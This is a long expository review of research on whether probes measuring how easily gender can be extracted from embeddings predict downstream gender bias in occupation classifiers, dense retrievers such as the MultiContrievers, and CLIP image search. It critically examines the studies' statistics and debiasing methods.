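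The scrubbed models were still biased despite their low compression. After retraining, their true-positive correlation was 0.71, about the same as that of the subsampled models, which had twice the compression. A probe could identify gender from the scrubbed models' vectors with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for the models trained on the original data. Words such as "software" and "nurse" reveal gender through occupation, and wording also differs by gender within an occupation. Among nurses, "midwife" pointed to women and "emergency" to men.

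In another experiment, they left the public version of RoBERTa unchanged, with its compression of 10.12, and trained only the classification layer on top. The true-positive correlation was 0.84 with the original biographies and 0.16 with subsampled ones, while accuracy rose slightly, from 82.4% to 83.1%. The encoder was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the classification layer, and no probe of the encoder's vectors could have predicted it.

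### How closely compression tracked bias

Orgad and colleagues also fitted a line relating compression to each outcome measure across all training runs. *R*² is the share of the variation in bias that the line accounts for. The table shows results for some of their measures. The false-positive gap compares how often the model wrongly assigns women and men to an occupation, and the independence gap compares the overall distribution of predictions for women and men.

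| Outcome measure | Occupations | Occupations, after retraining | Coreference | Coreference, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive gap, summed | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| True-positive gap, correlation | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| False-positive gap, summed | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Independence gap | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Sufficiency gap | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

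In occupation prediction, compression accounted for at most 35% of the variation in any measure before retraining. After retraining, it accounted for more of the variation in every measure except the false-positive sum, reaching 57% for the sufficiency gap. CEAT, the association test, accounted for at most 8% before or after retraining.

The coreference results look far stronger, but the probe there had a different task. It predicted whether an occupation was stereotypically male or female from the vector of the occupation word, with the pronouns in the sentence masked. It was tested on occupations that were not in its training data. While compression in the biographies measures how easily a person's gender can be extracted, here it measures how easily a stereotype can be extracted, which is very close to what WinoBias tests.

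The training runs also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The models fall into two groups, depending on whether their training data included counterfactual augmentation, which adds copies of sentences with male entities replaced by female ones. Without it, average compression was 1.98 or 2.07 and the F1 gap was 6.6 or 7.3 points. With it, compression was 1.50 or 1.54 and the gap was 2.3 or 2.4 points. A line through two well-separated groups will have a high *R*² even if compression is a poor predictor of the F1 gap within each group.

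There is some evidence that compression does more than separate the groups. Anonymising the training data by removing named entities raised compression slightly without significantly changing the F1 gap. After retraining, the anonymised models were more biased than those trained on the original data (7.4 points against 6.1), as expected from their higher compression. But of the two augmented versions, the one with slightly lower compression became the more biased after retraining.

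When Orgad and colleagues repeated the occupation experiment with another model, DeBERTa, *R*² never exceeded 0.08 before retraining or 0.25 afterwards. Most values again rose after retraining, so it is fair that they describe the trends as similar. But a measure that explains at most a quarter of the variation would be little help to an auditor who wants to predict bias in a new model.

### The untrained network

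The model fine-tuned on the original biographies had lower compression (4.12) than the RoBERTa copy with random weights (5.61), even though the fine-tuned model favours men and women along stereotypical lines and the random copy has learned nothing about gender or occupations. An auditor who approved only models with compression below 5 would approve the biased classifier and reject the random network.

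Fine-tuning a model to predict occupations discards information that the task doesn't need, which can make gender harder to extract while the model learns to make biased predictions from what remains. These results don't support a universal threshold for compression. Compression might still help an auditor compare versions of one model trained for the same task, but even that comparison is noisy, since compression had a standard deviation of 1.24 across the ten models fine-tuned on the original data, which differed only in their random seeds.

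In coreference the order was reversed, with 0.83 for the random network and 1.98 for the fine-tuned one. The probe had no pronouns to use there, and a random network contains no information about which unfamiliar occupations are stereotypically male. The recruiter's search is more like occupation prediction, because candidates' biographies usually contain pronouns and names.

### The same models, probed on other text

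All of these correlations come from measuring compression and bias on the same kind of text. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) kept the occupation models and their bias scores but measured compression on WinoBias sentences instead of biographies. *R*² for the sufficiency gap after retraining fell from 0.567 to 0.025, and it was no higher than 0.03 for any of the nine outcome measures.

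This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to probe an embedding model once and publish the result for all its customers. The change of text may not be the only cause. If Orgad and Belinkov labelled the WinoBias sentences as in the earlier study, their probe was predicting stereotypes instead of people's gender. Either way, the recruiter's auditor should probe the recruiter's own biographies and not rely on a public benchmark score. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) supports this caution with a proof that a representation designed without access to the data on which it will be judged cannot guarantee demographic parity.

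Outcome measures depend on the test data too. Orgad and Belinkov correlated the gender gap in precision, the share of a model's predictions that are correct, with the percentage of women in each occupation. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set but −0.89 on one subsampled to have equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. More than 90% of the nurses in Bias in Bios are women, so a model that predicts "nurse" too readily for women is usually right on the original data but makes many more errors on the balanced data.

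### Comparing different pretrained models

Orgad and colleagues compared versions of one model, but a company buying an embedding model has to choose between different models. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) compared five pretrained language models after fine-tuning them on Bias in Bios. Some intrinsic measures correlated weakly with the true-positive gap, but others correlated strongly, including a version of WEAT that uses the vector of the word itself instead of a vector for the whole sentence. With five models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and testing several measures makes it easier to find one that high by chance. The abstract of the published version (2022) reports "no tangible evidence of intrinsic bias relating to extrinsic bias".

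Delobelle and colleagues also found that small choices in an association test could change its result. Researchers often obtain a word's vector by placing the word in a supposedly neutral sentence. Bias scores from "There is the ..." and "The ... is there" had a slightly negative correlation, even though the two sentences use the same words.

*Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) covered a larger sample of 28 models, made up of seven pretrained models and three debiased versions of each. Its three intrinsic measures compare the likelihoods a model assigns to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. The paper correlated these measures with bias in occupation prediction using Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were −0.02, −0.17 and −0.20, and none was significant.

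The highest value, 0.53, came from the task most like search, in which a model rates the similarity of two sentences. An unbiased model should rate "A nurse is walking" as equally similar to "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking". Only one of the three intrinsic measures gave this value, and the other two gave −0.08 and 0.24. Debiasing also tended to lower the intrinsic scores while raising bias in occupation prediction. During fine-tuning, the models learned bias from the new task's data, whether or not they had been debiased first.

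*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) covers 19 contextualized language models and reports that intrinsic and extrinsic measures do not necessarily correlate, even after corrections for mismatches between the measures and for noisy data. Katô and Miyao point out that none of the 19 had been debiased, so they may not have varied enough in bias for a correlation to appear. That objection is reasonable, but a buyer comparing ordinary models faces the same lack of variation.

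### One measure before and after prompting

More recent work on chat models reports much higher correlations. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they used one measure for the pretrained model and another for the application. They used the same measure for both, which is the difference between how often a model picks an occupation as the referent of a male pronoun and how often it picks that occupation for a female pronoun.

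One study tested Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3 on WinoBias. The intrinsic measurement used the probabilities a model gave to the two possible continuations of a sentence. The extrinsic measurement used the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples in the prompt. Within each model, the two measurements had a correlation of at least 0.94 across 40 occupations.

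The correlation shows that a model that links engineers with men keeps doing so when a user prompts it. It doesn't show that a probe can predict bias, because both measurements test which of two occupations the model chooses, not how easily gender can be extracted from a vector. The correlation also reflects the pattern of bias across occupations, not the amount, so it would still be perfect if prompting halved the bias for every occupation.

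Someone choosing between the four models would want to know whether their order stays the same. The averages suggest that it does only in part:

| Model | Average bias before prompting | With examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1% | 29.2% |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0% | 11.2% |

The least biased model stayed the least biased, but the most biased one moved to third place. Four models are too few to establish a correlation across models in either direction.

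Researchers still disagree about how far the older results apply. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) points out that early studies mostly used static word embeddings and tasks very different from the decisions that language models now make. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), researchers increasingly treat bias as a set of measurements that depend on context.

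### A trained layer and a fixed dot product

The classification layer on top of RoBERTa works much like a set of searches. It has one weight vector for each occupation and scores a biography by the dot product of the biography's embedding with that vector. But the layer learns its weights from labelled examples, while the recruiter's search uses the embedding of the word "engineer".

Because of this difference, extractability can affect bias more directly in classifiers. In Bias in Bios, 84% of the software engineers are men, so a layer trained on these biographies can improve its predictions by using gender, which is easier to do when gender is easy to extract. A search engine with a fixed embedding model has no such training step, and its vector for "engineer" may have little or no gender component, so extractability should predict bias less well in search than in classification.

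A classification layer trained on balanced data can learn to ignore gender, as it did on the untouched RoBERTa model, but plain embedding search has no trained layer that could correct for a gendered query vector. Differences between classification layers had also obscured the link with compression, which became clearer for most measures when every layer was trained on the same biased data. Retrievers that rank by dot product have no such layers to obscure the link.

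In Orgad and colleagues' experiment, every retrained model had a layer that training rewarded for using gender. A fixed query vector gets no such training, and this is probably the most important difference between their experiment and search. Their *R*² of 0.57 is therefore better read as a favourable case for probing than as an estimate for search. *MultiContrievers*, which tested retrievers directly, did not find the relationship.

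## The direct test in text retrieval

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained 25 dense retrievers on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seeds. They probed each model for gender and occupation, checked whether the probe scores correlated with retrieval quality, and measured how much quality differed between queries about women and queries about men. The gap between the two kinds of query stayed the same when they removed gender from the embeddings, so they concluded that the embeddings do not cause it. The experiment is careful, but it does not measure how female and male candidates rank against each other, which is what determines the recruiter's shortlist.

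### Why easy extraction might lead to bias

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked why fine-tuned language models often rely on a crude cue when probes show that they also encode the right information. They considered a classifier that could use either a target feature, which always gives the right label, or a spurious feature, which usually appears with the target in the training data but misleads when it appears alone. They predicted that a model would be more likely to adopt the target feature if it was easy to extract compared with the spurious feature, or if the training data contained many counterexamples (examples with only the spurious feature).

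For biographies, the target might be evidence that someone works in mathematics, and the spurious feature might be being a man. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues worry that if gender is easier to extract than profession, a model may learn to recognise mathematicians by their gender. Training would penalise this mistake only slightly, because few of the mathematicians are women.

Lovering and colleagues first tested their prediction with a small neural network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. They used the online code to measure each feature's extractability in bits, where fewer bits mean the feature is easier to extract. They then divided the bits for the spurious feature by the bits for the target feature.

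| Target feature | Kilobits for the target | Spurious bits divided by target bits |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| It has a repeated number anywhere | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| Its first and last numbers match | 397.64 | 0.001 |

With the easiest target, the network stopped relying on the number 2 when only one training example in a thousand was a counterexample. With the hardest, it kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data. (The last two targets took more than the 200 kilobits of the uniform code, because probes trained on few examples were confidently wrong.)

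They then fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one of their 20 training sets, a model could either learn that verbs agree with their subjects (the target feature) or check whether the noun before the verb was singular (the spurious feature). Each set could include counterexamples, which are sentences where the spurious feature gives the wrong answer, and they looked for the smallest share of these at which the model classified almost perfectly. The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that the relationship is causal.

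*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the argument to reinforcement learning. However, *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), which used the same kind of probe, reports that methods meant to stop a model from relying on a bias can make that bias easier to extract. A model therefore doesn't necessarily rely heavily on a bias that is easy to extract.

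The argument does not transfer directly to search. In it, a feature's extractability before fine-tuning predicts what the model will learn during fine-tuning. For the 25 retrievers, the relevant measurement would therefore be on the BERT models they started from. A measurement on the finished retriever predicts what further training might do, and plain embedding search involves no further training. Lovering and colleagues also let the whole model adapt when they measured extractability, instead of training a probe on frozen embeddings.

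Occupation is also a less reliable target than the one Lovering and colleagues used. When a biography leaves someone's job unclear, gender is weak but real evidence about the job, and even an ideal classifier trained for accuracy would use it. But counterexamples are common. About half the people in Bias in Bios are men who are not software engineers, which matches the highest share of counterexamples that Lovering and colleagues tried. A model trained on these biographies is therefore unlikely to treat every man as a software engineer, but it could easily learn to give men a small advantage.

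### Twenty-five retrievers from one recipe

The retrievers are copies of Contriever, a model from *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval* (2021) trained without labelled searches. Its developers started from BERT, cut documents into chunks, and trained the model to give chunks more similar embeddings if they came from the same document than if they came from different ones. On most of BEIR, a collection of retrieval benchmarks, Contriever was competitive with the keyword method BM25 at getting relevant documents into the top 100 results. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues chose it because people download it about a hundred times as often as other popular retrievers.

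They started from 25 BERT models instead of one, using the MultiBerts, which other researchers had trained with different random starting weights and data orderings. Turning a MultiBert into a retriever adds no new weights, so the random seed at that stage only changes the order of the training texts. They trained each retriever, called a "MultiContriever", for 500,000 steps on an even mix of Wikipedia and web text from 2019, which took about two and a half days on 32 graphics processors.

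This kind of training rewards a model for encoding gender. Two chunks of one biography are about the same person, so a chunk that says "she" is unlikely to belong with one that says "he". The gain is limited because the training settings include a queue of 131,072 chunks for comparison, and picking one chunk out of that many takes 17 bits of information. Gender supplies at most one of those bits, and occupation can supply more.

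The training may also reward a link between gender and occupation. Suppose one chunk describes an engineer's childhood and another describes the bridges the same engineer built. If most engineers in the data are men, a model can use the word "he" in the first chunk as a small hint that the second belongs with it. A query vector for "engineer" could then lean male, which would hurt the women in the recruiter's search.

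Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues probed the models on two sets of biographies, Bias in Bios and a set from Wikipedia. Bias in Bios has labels for gender and 28 occupations, and contains 255,710 biographies for training and 98,344 for testing. Professors and physicians make up a third of the set, while rappers and personal trainers together make up less than 1%. The Wikipedia biographies had usable labels only for gender. The researchers checked labels by hand and agreed with all of those from Bias in Bios and 88% of those from the Wikipedia set, so they based most of their analysis on Bias in Bios.

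### More gender and more occupation

Gender and occupation were both easier to extract from the retrievers than from the MultiBerts. Gender compression rose by 4 to 12 points, or 9% to 47%, depending on the seed. Occupation compression rose by 1.7 to 2.12 points, or 19% to 38%. The retrievers also differed less from one another than the MultiBerts did.

The gender figures are large, but they describe small differences between nearly perfect probes. If the largest rise in points was also the largest in percent, the MultiBerts had compressions of roughly 26 to 44 and the retrievers roughly 38 to 48. A compression of 26 means 0.038 bits per label, and 48 means 0.021. A linear probe would probably almost always be right at either level, so the largest possible selection gap would be close to 100 points for both groups of models.

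Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues put more weight on the ratio of gender compression to occupation compression, which was lower in the retrievers. They infer from the shortcut argument that the retrievers should be slightly less likely than the MultiBerts to use gender in place of occupation. The published ranges suggest that the ratio was lower on average but not for every seed. Occupation compression rose by at most 38% in the model whose gender compression rose by 47%, so that model's ratio must have risen by at least 6%.

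The ratio is also hard to interpret because gender has two possible labels and occupation has 28. If both attributes had a compression of 10, encoding would take 0.1 bits per gender label and 0.48 bits per occupation label. Lovering and colleagues didn't have this problem because they compared pairs of yes-or-no features.

### The same training, different retrievers

The seeds made little difference to training accuracy, which levelled off at about 69% for all of the models whose training curves Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues describe. The models' average scores on BEIR were also usually the same as the original Contriever's, but their scores on individual datasets varied widely. On Climate-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, all 24 new models in the analysis did much better than the original. On ArguAna, a dataset for finding arguments, 20 of them beat it by up to 6.3 points.

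No seed was consistently best across the 14 datasets. Seed 24 had the highest average but came first on only one dataset, and seed 2, which had the second-highest average, came first on none. Seed 4 was best on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, and worst on FiQA, a set of financial questions. Seed 10 was worst on six datasets and best on TREC-COVID, although that dataset has only 50 queries.

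On three datasets, the best seeds beat all four supervised dense retrievers (models trained on labelled searches) in the original BEIR comparison. This shows how much the seed matters, but the comparison is unfair because the best of 24 runs will typically score about two standard deviations above the average run by luck alone, while each supervised model had only one published score.

Seed 13 is the model missing from the analysis. It trained normally and reached the same accuracy as the others, but scored between 2 and 20 points on every BEIR dataset. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues retrained it once to confirm the result and twice more with different data orders, and it failed each time. Its embeddings were on average about 1.5 times as long as the other models', and their lengths had six times the variance. They suspect that the dot product loses information when some pairs of embeddings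 are nearly at right angles, as many of this model's are. The lengths might also explain the failure, since a document with a very long vector can outrank better matches for many queries.

To separate the effect of the starting model from that of data order, they took the best, the worst and a middling MultiBert and retrained a retriever from each with five different data orders. The starting model mattered more on average, but a favorable data order could still produce a good retriever from a poor starting model.

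Other studies disagree about how much seeds matter in retrieval. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found the variation in transformer models on three classification tasks "so great that the results are effectively unknown". *Why Advanced Encoders Lag on Sparse Retrieval?* (2026) trained one retriever with five seeds and found a standard deviation of only 0.04 points in its average BEIR score. These findings are compatible with the MultiContriever results, because the five runs shared a pretrained model and an average over many datasets can remain stable while the individual scores vary. On a single dataset, TREC DL-19, the standard deviation was 0.69.

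### Questions that need gender

If contrastive training makes gender easier to extract, one might expect the models with the highest gender compression to be the best retrievers. On most of the BEIR datasets they were not. The main text of *MultiContrievers* says that neither gender nor occupation compression correlates with performance on Natural Questions or on MS MARCO, a set of Bing searches. The appendix lists four significant correlations for gender, and one of them is for Natural Questions:

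| Dataset | Task | Correlation with gender compression |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search questions | 0.42 |
| SciFact | Fact-checking | 0.41 |
| Touché-2020 | Finding arguments | 0.31 |
| ArguAna | Finding arguments | −0.41 |

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reasonably call the overall relationship weak. With 24 models, an ordinary correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be significant, so the 0.31 would be significant only under a rank-based measure such as Kendall's τ. None of the four correlations would remain significant after a strict correction for testing 14 datasets. But their statement that Natural Questions shows no correlation contradicts their appendix. They set aside the correlations for occupation because only three of the 24 models had compressions that differed much from the rest.

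The researchers suspected that gender information helps with some queries but that the many others hide the effect, so they built NQ-gender from Natural Questions to test this. They found candidate queries by automatically searching for gendered words, which also returned false positives such as "Who starred in O Brother Where Art Thou?", where "Brother" is just part of a film title. Two of the researchers then labelled 816 queries by hand and discarded those on which they disagreed. They recorded the gender of each query's subject and whether the query constrains the gender of the answer. For example, a question about the sister in *Home Alone 3* constrains it because the film could also have a brother, while a question about "the actress that played Bee" doesn't because "Who played Bee?" has the same answer.

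About 416 of the 816 queries (51%) constrain gender. If the published split of 59% female and 41% male applies to these, roughly 245 are about women and 171 about men.

Models with higher gender compression retrieved better on the gendered queries, and the correlation was strong, but there was no correlation on neutral queries about people and other entities. This makes the correlation of 0.42 across all of Natural Questions less surprising, since a strong effect on a minority of queries would look weaker overall. It is also good evidence that compression can measure something a search engine uses, even when all the probes are close to perfect.

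### Deleting gender

A correlation across seeds could still come from something else that improves along with gender compression. To test for this, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used INLP to project gender out of the embeddings.

Performance fell by 5 points on the gendered queries and stayed the same on the neutral ones. The models had therefore been using gender to answer queries that depend on it, and the projection had not damaged the search in general.

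Queries about women and queries about men lost about the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected the gap to shrink, because Orgad and colleagues had found that classifiers became less biased as gender became harder to extract. Orgad and colleagues had removed gendered words from the text instead of using INLP, but repeating their experiment with INLP gave equivalent results. The removal method is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies.

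INLP left some gender information in the embeddings. Gender compression afterwards was 1.4, which the paper describes as nearly none, but a probe that ignores the embeddings gets 1.007 on Bias in Bios. A compression of 1.4 means 0.71 bits per label. A well-calibrated probe at that level is right for between 64% and 80% of people, depending on whether it makes very confident predictions for a few of them or moderately confident predictions for everyone. Guessing "man" every time would be right for 55%. Some of the remaining information may be nonlinear, which a dot product can't use directly, and the 5-point drop shows that the projection removed gender information the search had used. But a small part of the gap could still depend on the gender information that remains.

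### Where the gap comes from

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues infer that the gap comes from the corpus, the queries or both. Articles about women might be less informative, as earlier research had found for Wikipedia, or the questions about women might be harder in some way. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test either. The researchers arrived at them by ruling out other causes, and they ruled out less than the paper's abstract suggests.

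The removal test shows only that the gap does not depend on the gender information INLP deleted. This is narrower than the abstract's claim that the models' representations do not cause the bias. Embeddings can serve women worse in other ways. Suppose a model was trained on many more biographies of men and learned to tell male politicians apart better than female ones. Queries about female politicians would then return the wrong woman more often. This fault would be in the embeddings, and deleting gender information would not fix it.

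Running BM25, a keyword method that uses no embeddings, on the same questions would be an easy check. If it showed the same gap, the gap would probably come from the corpus and the queries. If its gap were much smaller, the embedding model would be the more likely source.

The equal losses are a little puzzling. Of the Wikipedia biographies, 85% are about men. If the competing passages were as unbalanced, knowing that the answer is a woman would rule out 85% of them, while knowing that it is a man would rule out only 15%, so deleting gender should hurt queries about women much more. Perhaps the passages that compete for a typical question are more balanced, or the questions contain enough other clues.

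Chance could also explain the gap. Scores often jump between 0 and 1 from one query to the next, so a standard deviation of 0.4 is a reasonable guess. With 245 queries about women and 171 about men, the difference between the two averages would then have a standard error of about 4 points, and a gap of less than about 8 points could be due to which queries were included. Testing 24 models doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because they all answer the same queries.

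The study does not report the correlation across seeds between gender compression and the size of the gap, although it reports such correlations for performance. It therefore tests whether removing gender information removes the inequality, but not whether models with higher extractability are more unequal. A strong relationship is probably unlikely, because the equal losses after removal suggest that higher gender compression seems to help both groups of queries alike, but this is a guess until someone computes the correlation. With 24 models, the true correlation would have to be about 0.55 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

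Goldfarb-Tarrant's doctoral thesis, *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing* (2024), covers both lines of work. Its abstract recommends information-theoretic probing as "predictive of downstream bias and robust to different modelling choices", and attributes the bias in retrieval to queries or corpora. Both conclusions can be true if probing predicts bias in classifiers but not differences in retrieval quality. The recommendation is too broad for someone choosing a search engine, and "robust" is a generous description even for classifiers, given the weak results with DeBERTa.

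### The search for "engineer"

All the bias results come from queries in which gender is part of the question. For example, a retriever looking for the sister in a film should use gender. The shortcut argument is about queries where gender should make no difference but the model uses it anyway. NQ-gender contains neutral queries, but they were used only to check that the search still worked after gender information was removed. Nobody measured whether the results for these neutral queries favoured documents about men or about women.

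In the notation used earlier, the query vector for a gendered question has, and should have, a large component *c* along the gender direction. For "engineer", *c* should be close to zero, and any unfair advantage arises when it is not. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier studies have shown that dense retrievers often score male-gendered documents above female or neutral versions of the same text.

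Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues chose gendered queries to study questions whose answers require gender information. But these queries give the recruiter's auditor no evidence for or against unequal allocation, because the women in NQ-gender are the subjects of questions and don't compete with men for exposure or a limited number of places.

The researchers probed the embeddings for occupation and compared the results with performance, but their bias analysis did not remove occupation from the embeddings or relate it to the gap. Occupation may matter as much as gender in a search over candidates. If a model represents occupation poorly, the ranking for "engineer" depends more on whatever else the query vector contains, including any association with men.

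### Newer retrievers and unused models

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only one architecture and one language, and note that linear removal might not work in languages that encode gender in more complex ways than English. The limit on architecture has since become more serious. In *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026), dense retrievers built on decoder-only language models, the type behind chatbots, performed best overall, and one of them, NV-Embed-v2, scored highest on BEIR. These models differ from Contriever in size and training, and most companies buying an embedding model today would choose among them or their successors.

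Nobody appears to have published a replication of the study or a later bias analysis of its models, although Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues released all 25 of them with their intermediate checkpoints and code. The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could embed a balanced set of biographies with each of the 24 usable models, search for "engineer" and a few dozen other occupations, and compare the selection gaps with gender and occupation compression. The models share their architecture and training data, so differences in design could not obscure the relationship. Also measuring *c* for each query would show whether the gaps vary with the amount of gender information in the biographies or with the lean of the query.

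## What image search shows

Studies of image search test queries where gender should make no difference, which the bias analysis of the MultiContrievers left out. A search for "engineer" returns pictures of people, and a researcher can count the men and women among them. Most of these studies use CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and another for text. Its training places images close to their captions in a shared space, so a search engine can rank images by their cosine similarity to a query.

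Unbalanced image results are mainly a representational harm, but the ranking works the same way as in the recruiter's search. The system compares a fixed query vector with a stored vector for each item, then applies a cut-off.

### Counting the men and women

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, built an image collection that later studies reused. In July 2013 they downloaded Google's top 100 images for each of 96 occupations and had three online workers label the gender of the people in each image. They kept 45 occupations and dropped those that were hard to label, such as hairdresser, where many pictures also showed a client. For an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, they estimated that about 45% of the people in Google's images would be women. They also showed participants manipulated search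 results, which shifted the participants' estimates of how many women work in an occupation by about 7% on average.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, wanted many more queries. They took captions from two photo collections, MS-COCO and Flickr30K, and replaced or removed the gendered words, so that "a little girl" became "a little child". They labelled an image male if its original captions mentioned only men, female if they mentioned only women, and neutral otherwise. Their measure averages the following over all queries:

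$$\Delta_K=\frac{N_{\text{male}}-N_{\text{female}}}{N_{\text{male}}+N_{\text{female}}},$$

where the counts cover the top *K* images, and a list with no male or female images scores zero. Three male images, one female image and six neutral ones would score 0.5. The average, Bias@*K*, is signed, like Rank Bias for text.

Kong and colleagues use AbsBias@*K*, which takes the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women for each query and divides it by *K*. A list of 70 men and 30 women scores 0.4, the same as a list of 30 men and 70 women.

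### Deleting the dimensions that carry gender

Wang and colleagues reduced the bias with a method they call clipping. They estimated how much mutual information each number in CLIP's image embeddings shares with the gender label. They then deleted the 100 numbers with the most mutual information from both the image and query vectors, and ranked the images using the remaining 400. The table shows their Bias@10 scores converted into the average share of men among the male and female images in the top ten.

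| Collection | Men, before | Men, after | Recall@10, before | Recall@10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, 1,000 images | 63% | 60% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| MS-COCO, 5,000 images | 61% | 58% | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Flickr30K | 68% | 65% | 93.6% | 91.3% |

Clipping reduced Bias@10 by 18% to 24%, which amounts to a drop of only about three percentage points in the share of men. Deleting more dimensions quickly made the search much less accurate. With 400 deleted, Recall@10 on the smaller MS-COCO set was 34.2%, so the one correct image appeared in the top ten for about a third of queries.

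Wang and colleagues also tested clipping on Kay and colleagues' images. For each occupation, they compared how similar the men's and women's pictures were, on average, to the occupation's name. Clipping lowered the average absolute difference from 0.0111 to 0.0064, but it increased the difference for "doctor" and "police officer". Deleting the same dimensions can therefore narrow the difference for one query and widen it for another, as one would expect if query vectors lean differently for different occupations.

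Kong and colleagues ran a stronger version on the 45 occupations, deleting 312 of CLIP's 512 dimensions. They compared this with adversarial training and with published prompt tokens that other researchers had also trained against an adversary.

| Method | AbsBias@100 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 0.623 | 58.3% |
| Learned prompt | 0.637 | 59.3% |
| Clipping | 0.377 | 47.0% |
| Adversarial training | 0.232 | 44.0% |
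| Balancing, gender from a trained classifier | 0.140 | 50.3% |
| Balancing, gender from text prompts | 0.056 | 46.1% |
| Balancing, true gender | 0.000 | 49.1% |
| Random choice of relevant images | 0.637 | n/a |

Clipping and adversarial training clearly made the results more balanced. This is some evidence that gender information in the embeddings affects rankings for neutral queries, which the removal test on gendered questions could not show. But recall fell by 11 and 14 points, so damage to the search may explain part of the improvement. The researchers did not check this by deleting 312 random dimensions as a control.

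Neither team trained a probe on the clipped vectors, so these experiments also don't show how much less extractable gender became. Clipping evaluates each dimension separately, but a probe can combine many dimensions that each contain little information about gender.

### How unbalanced was the collection?

Kong and colleagues argue that gender-blind embeddings only reproduce the collection's gender balance, and they illustrate this with the query "engineer". They sorted about 3,000 images by similarity to the query, divided them into 100 groups and measured the gender balance of each. With unmodified CLIP, higher-scoring groups had more men. After clipping, the scores were almost unrelated to gender, but men were the majority throughout the ranking.

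The argument is mathematically sound, but their figures for the collection's gender imbalance are inconsistent. They write that the results for most occupations after clipping cluster around 0.4, and that this is exactly the imbalance of the whole collection. An imbalance of 0.4 would mean 70% men. Later they give the ratio of men to women as about 61:49, which is an imbalance of 0.11. Those numbers add up to 110 rather than 100, so 49 may be a misprint for 39, which would make the imbalance 0.22.

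According to the paper's appendix, Kong and colleagues drew the random images only from those relevant to each query, not from the whole collection. This explains why the random baseline of 0.637 seems to contradict all three figures. The baseline measures the imbalance within a typical occupation, equivalent to 82 men and 18 women or the reverse. The imbalance across the whole collection is smaller because occupations dominated by women partly offset those dominated by men.

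If the collection's imbalance is 0.4, clipping brought the results to the level expected of a gender-blind ranking, and adversarial training brought them below it, which independence from gender cannot explain. If the imbalance is 0.22, adversarial training (0.232) reached the gender-blind level, and the clipped results are still noticeably skewed.

The random baseline also helps to interpret CLIP's score of 0.623. In this test, an image counts as relevant to "engineer" because Google returned it for that word in 2013. A search engine that found exactly the relevant images would have perfect recall and an AbsBias of about 0.64. A search engine therefore can't have both high recall and equal numbers of men and women on this test, and a high AbsBias alone doesn't show that CLIP favours one gender.

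A rough calculation suggests that CLIP's rankings do lean with the stereotype. Suppose the relevant images it found had the usual gender mix for their occupation, and the other images in its top 100 had the mix of the whole collection. With a recall of 58.3%, AbsBias could then be at most about

$$0.583\times0.637+0.417\times0.4\approx0.54,$$

or 0.46 if the collection's imbalance is 0.22. The measured value is higher than both. CLIP must either have preferred relevant images of the more common gender or filled the remaining places with people of that gender from other occupations. This could be an effect of gender itself or of things that go with it, such as helmets and building sites. For the clipped vectors, the same calculation gives limits of 0.51 and 0.42, and the measured 0.377 is below both, so there is no longer clear evidence of a lean.

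### A repair that needs gender to be recoverable

Kong and colleagues' own method leaves the embeddings alone and balances the results afterwards:

1. Predict whether each image shows a man, a woman or nobody whose gender is apparent.
2. Rank the three groups separately by similarity to the query.
3. Compare the average score of the best remaining man and woman with the score of the best remaining neutral image. Add the pair or the neutral image to the results, whichever scores higher.
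4. Repeat until the list is full.

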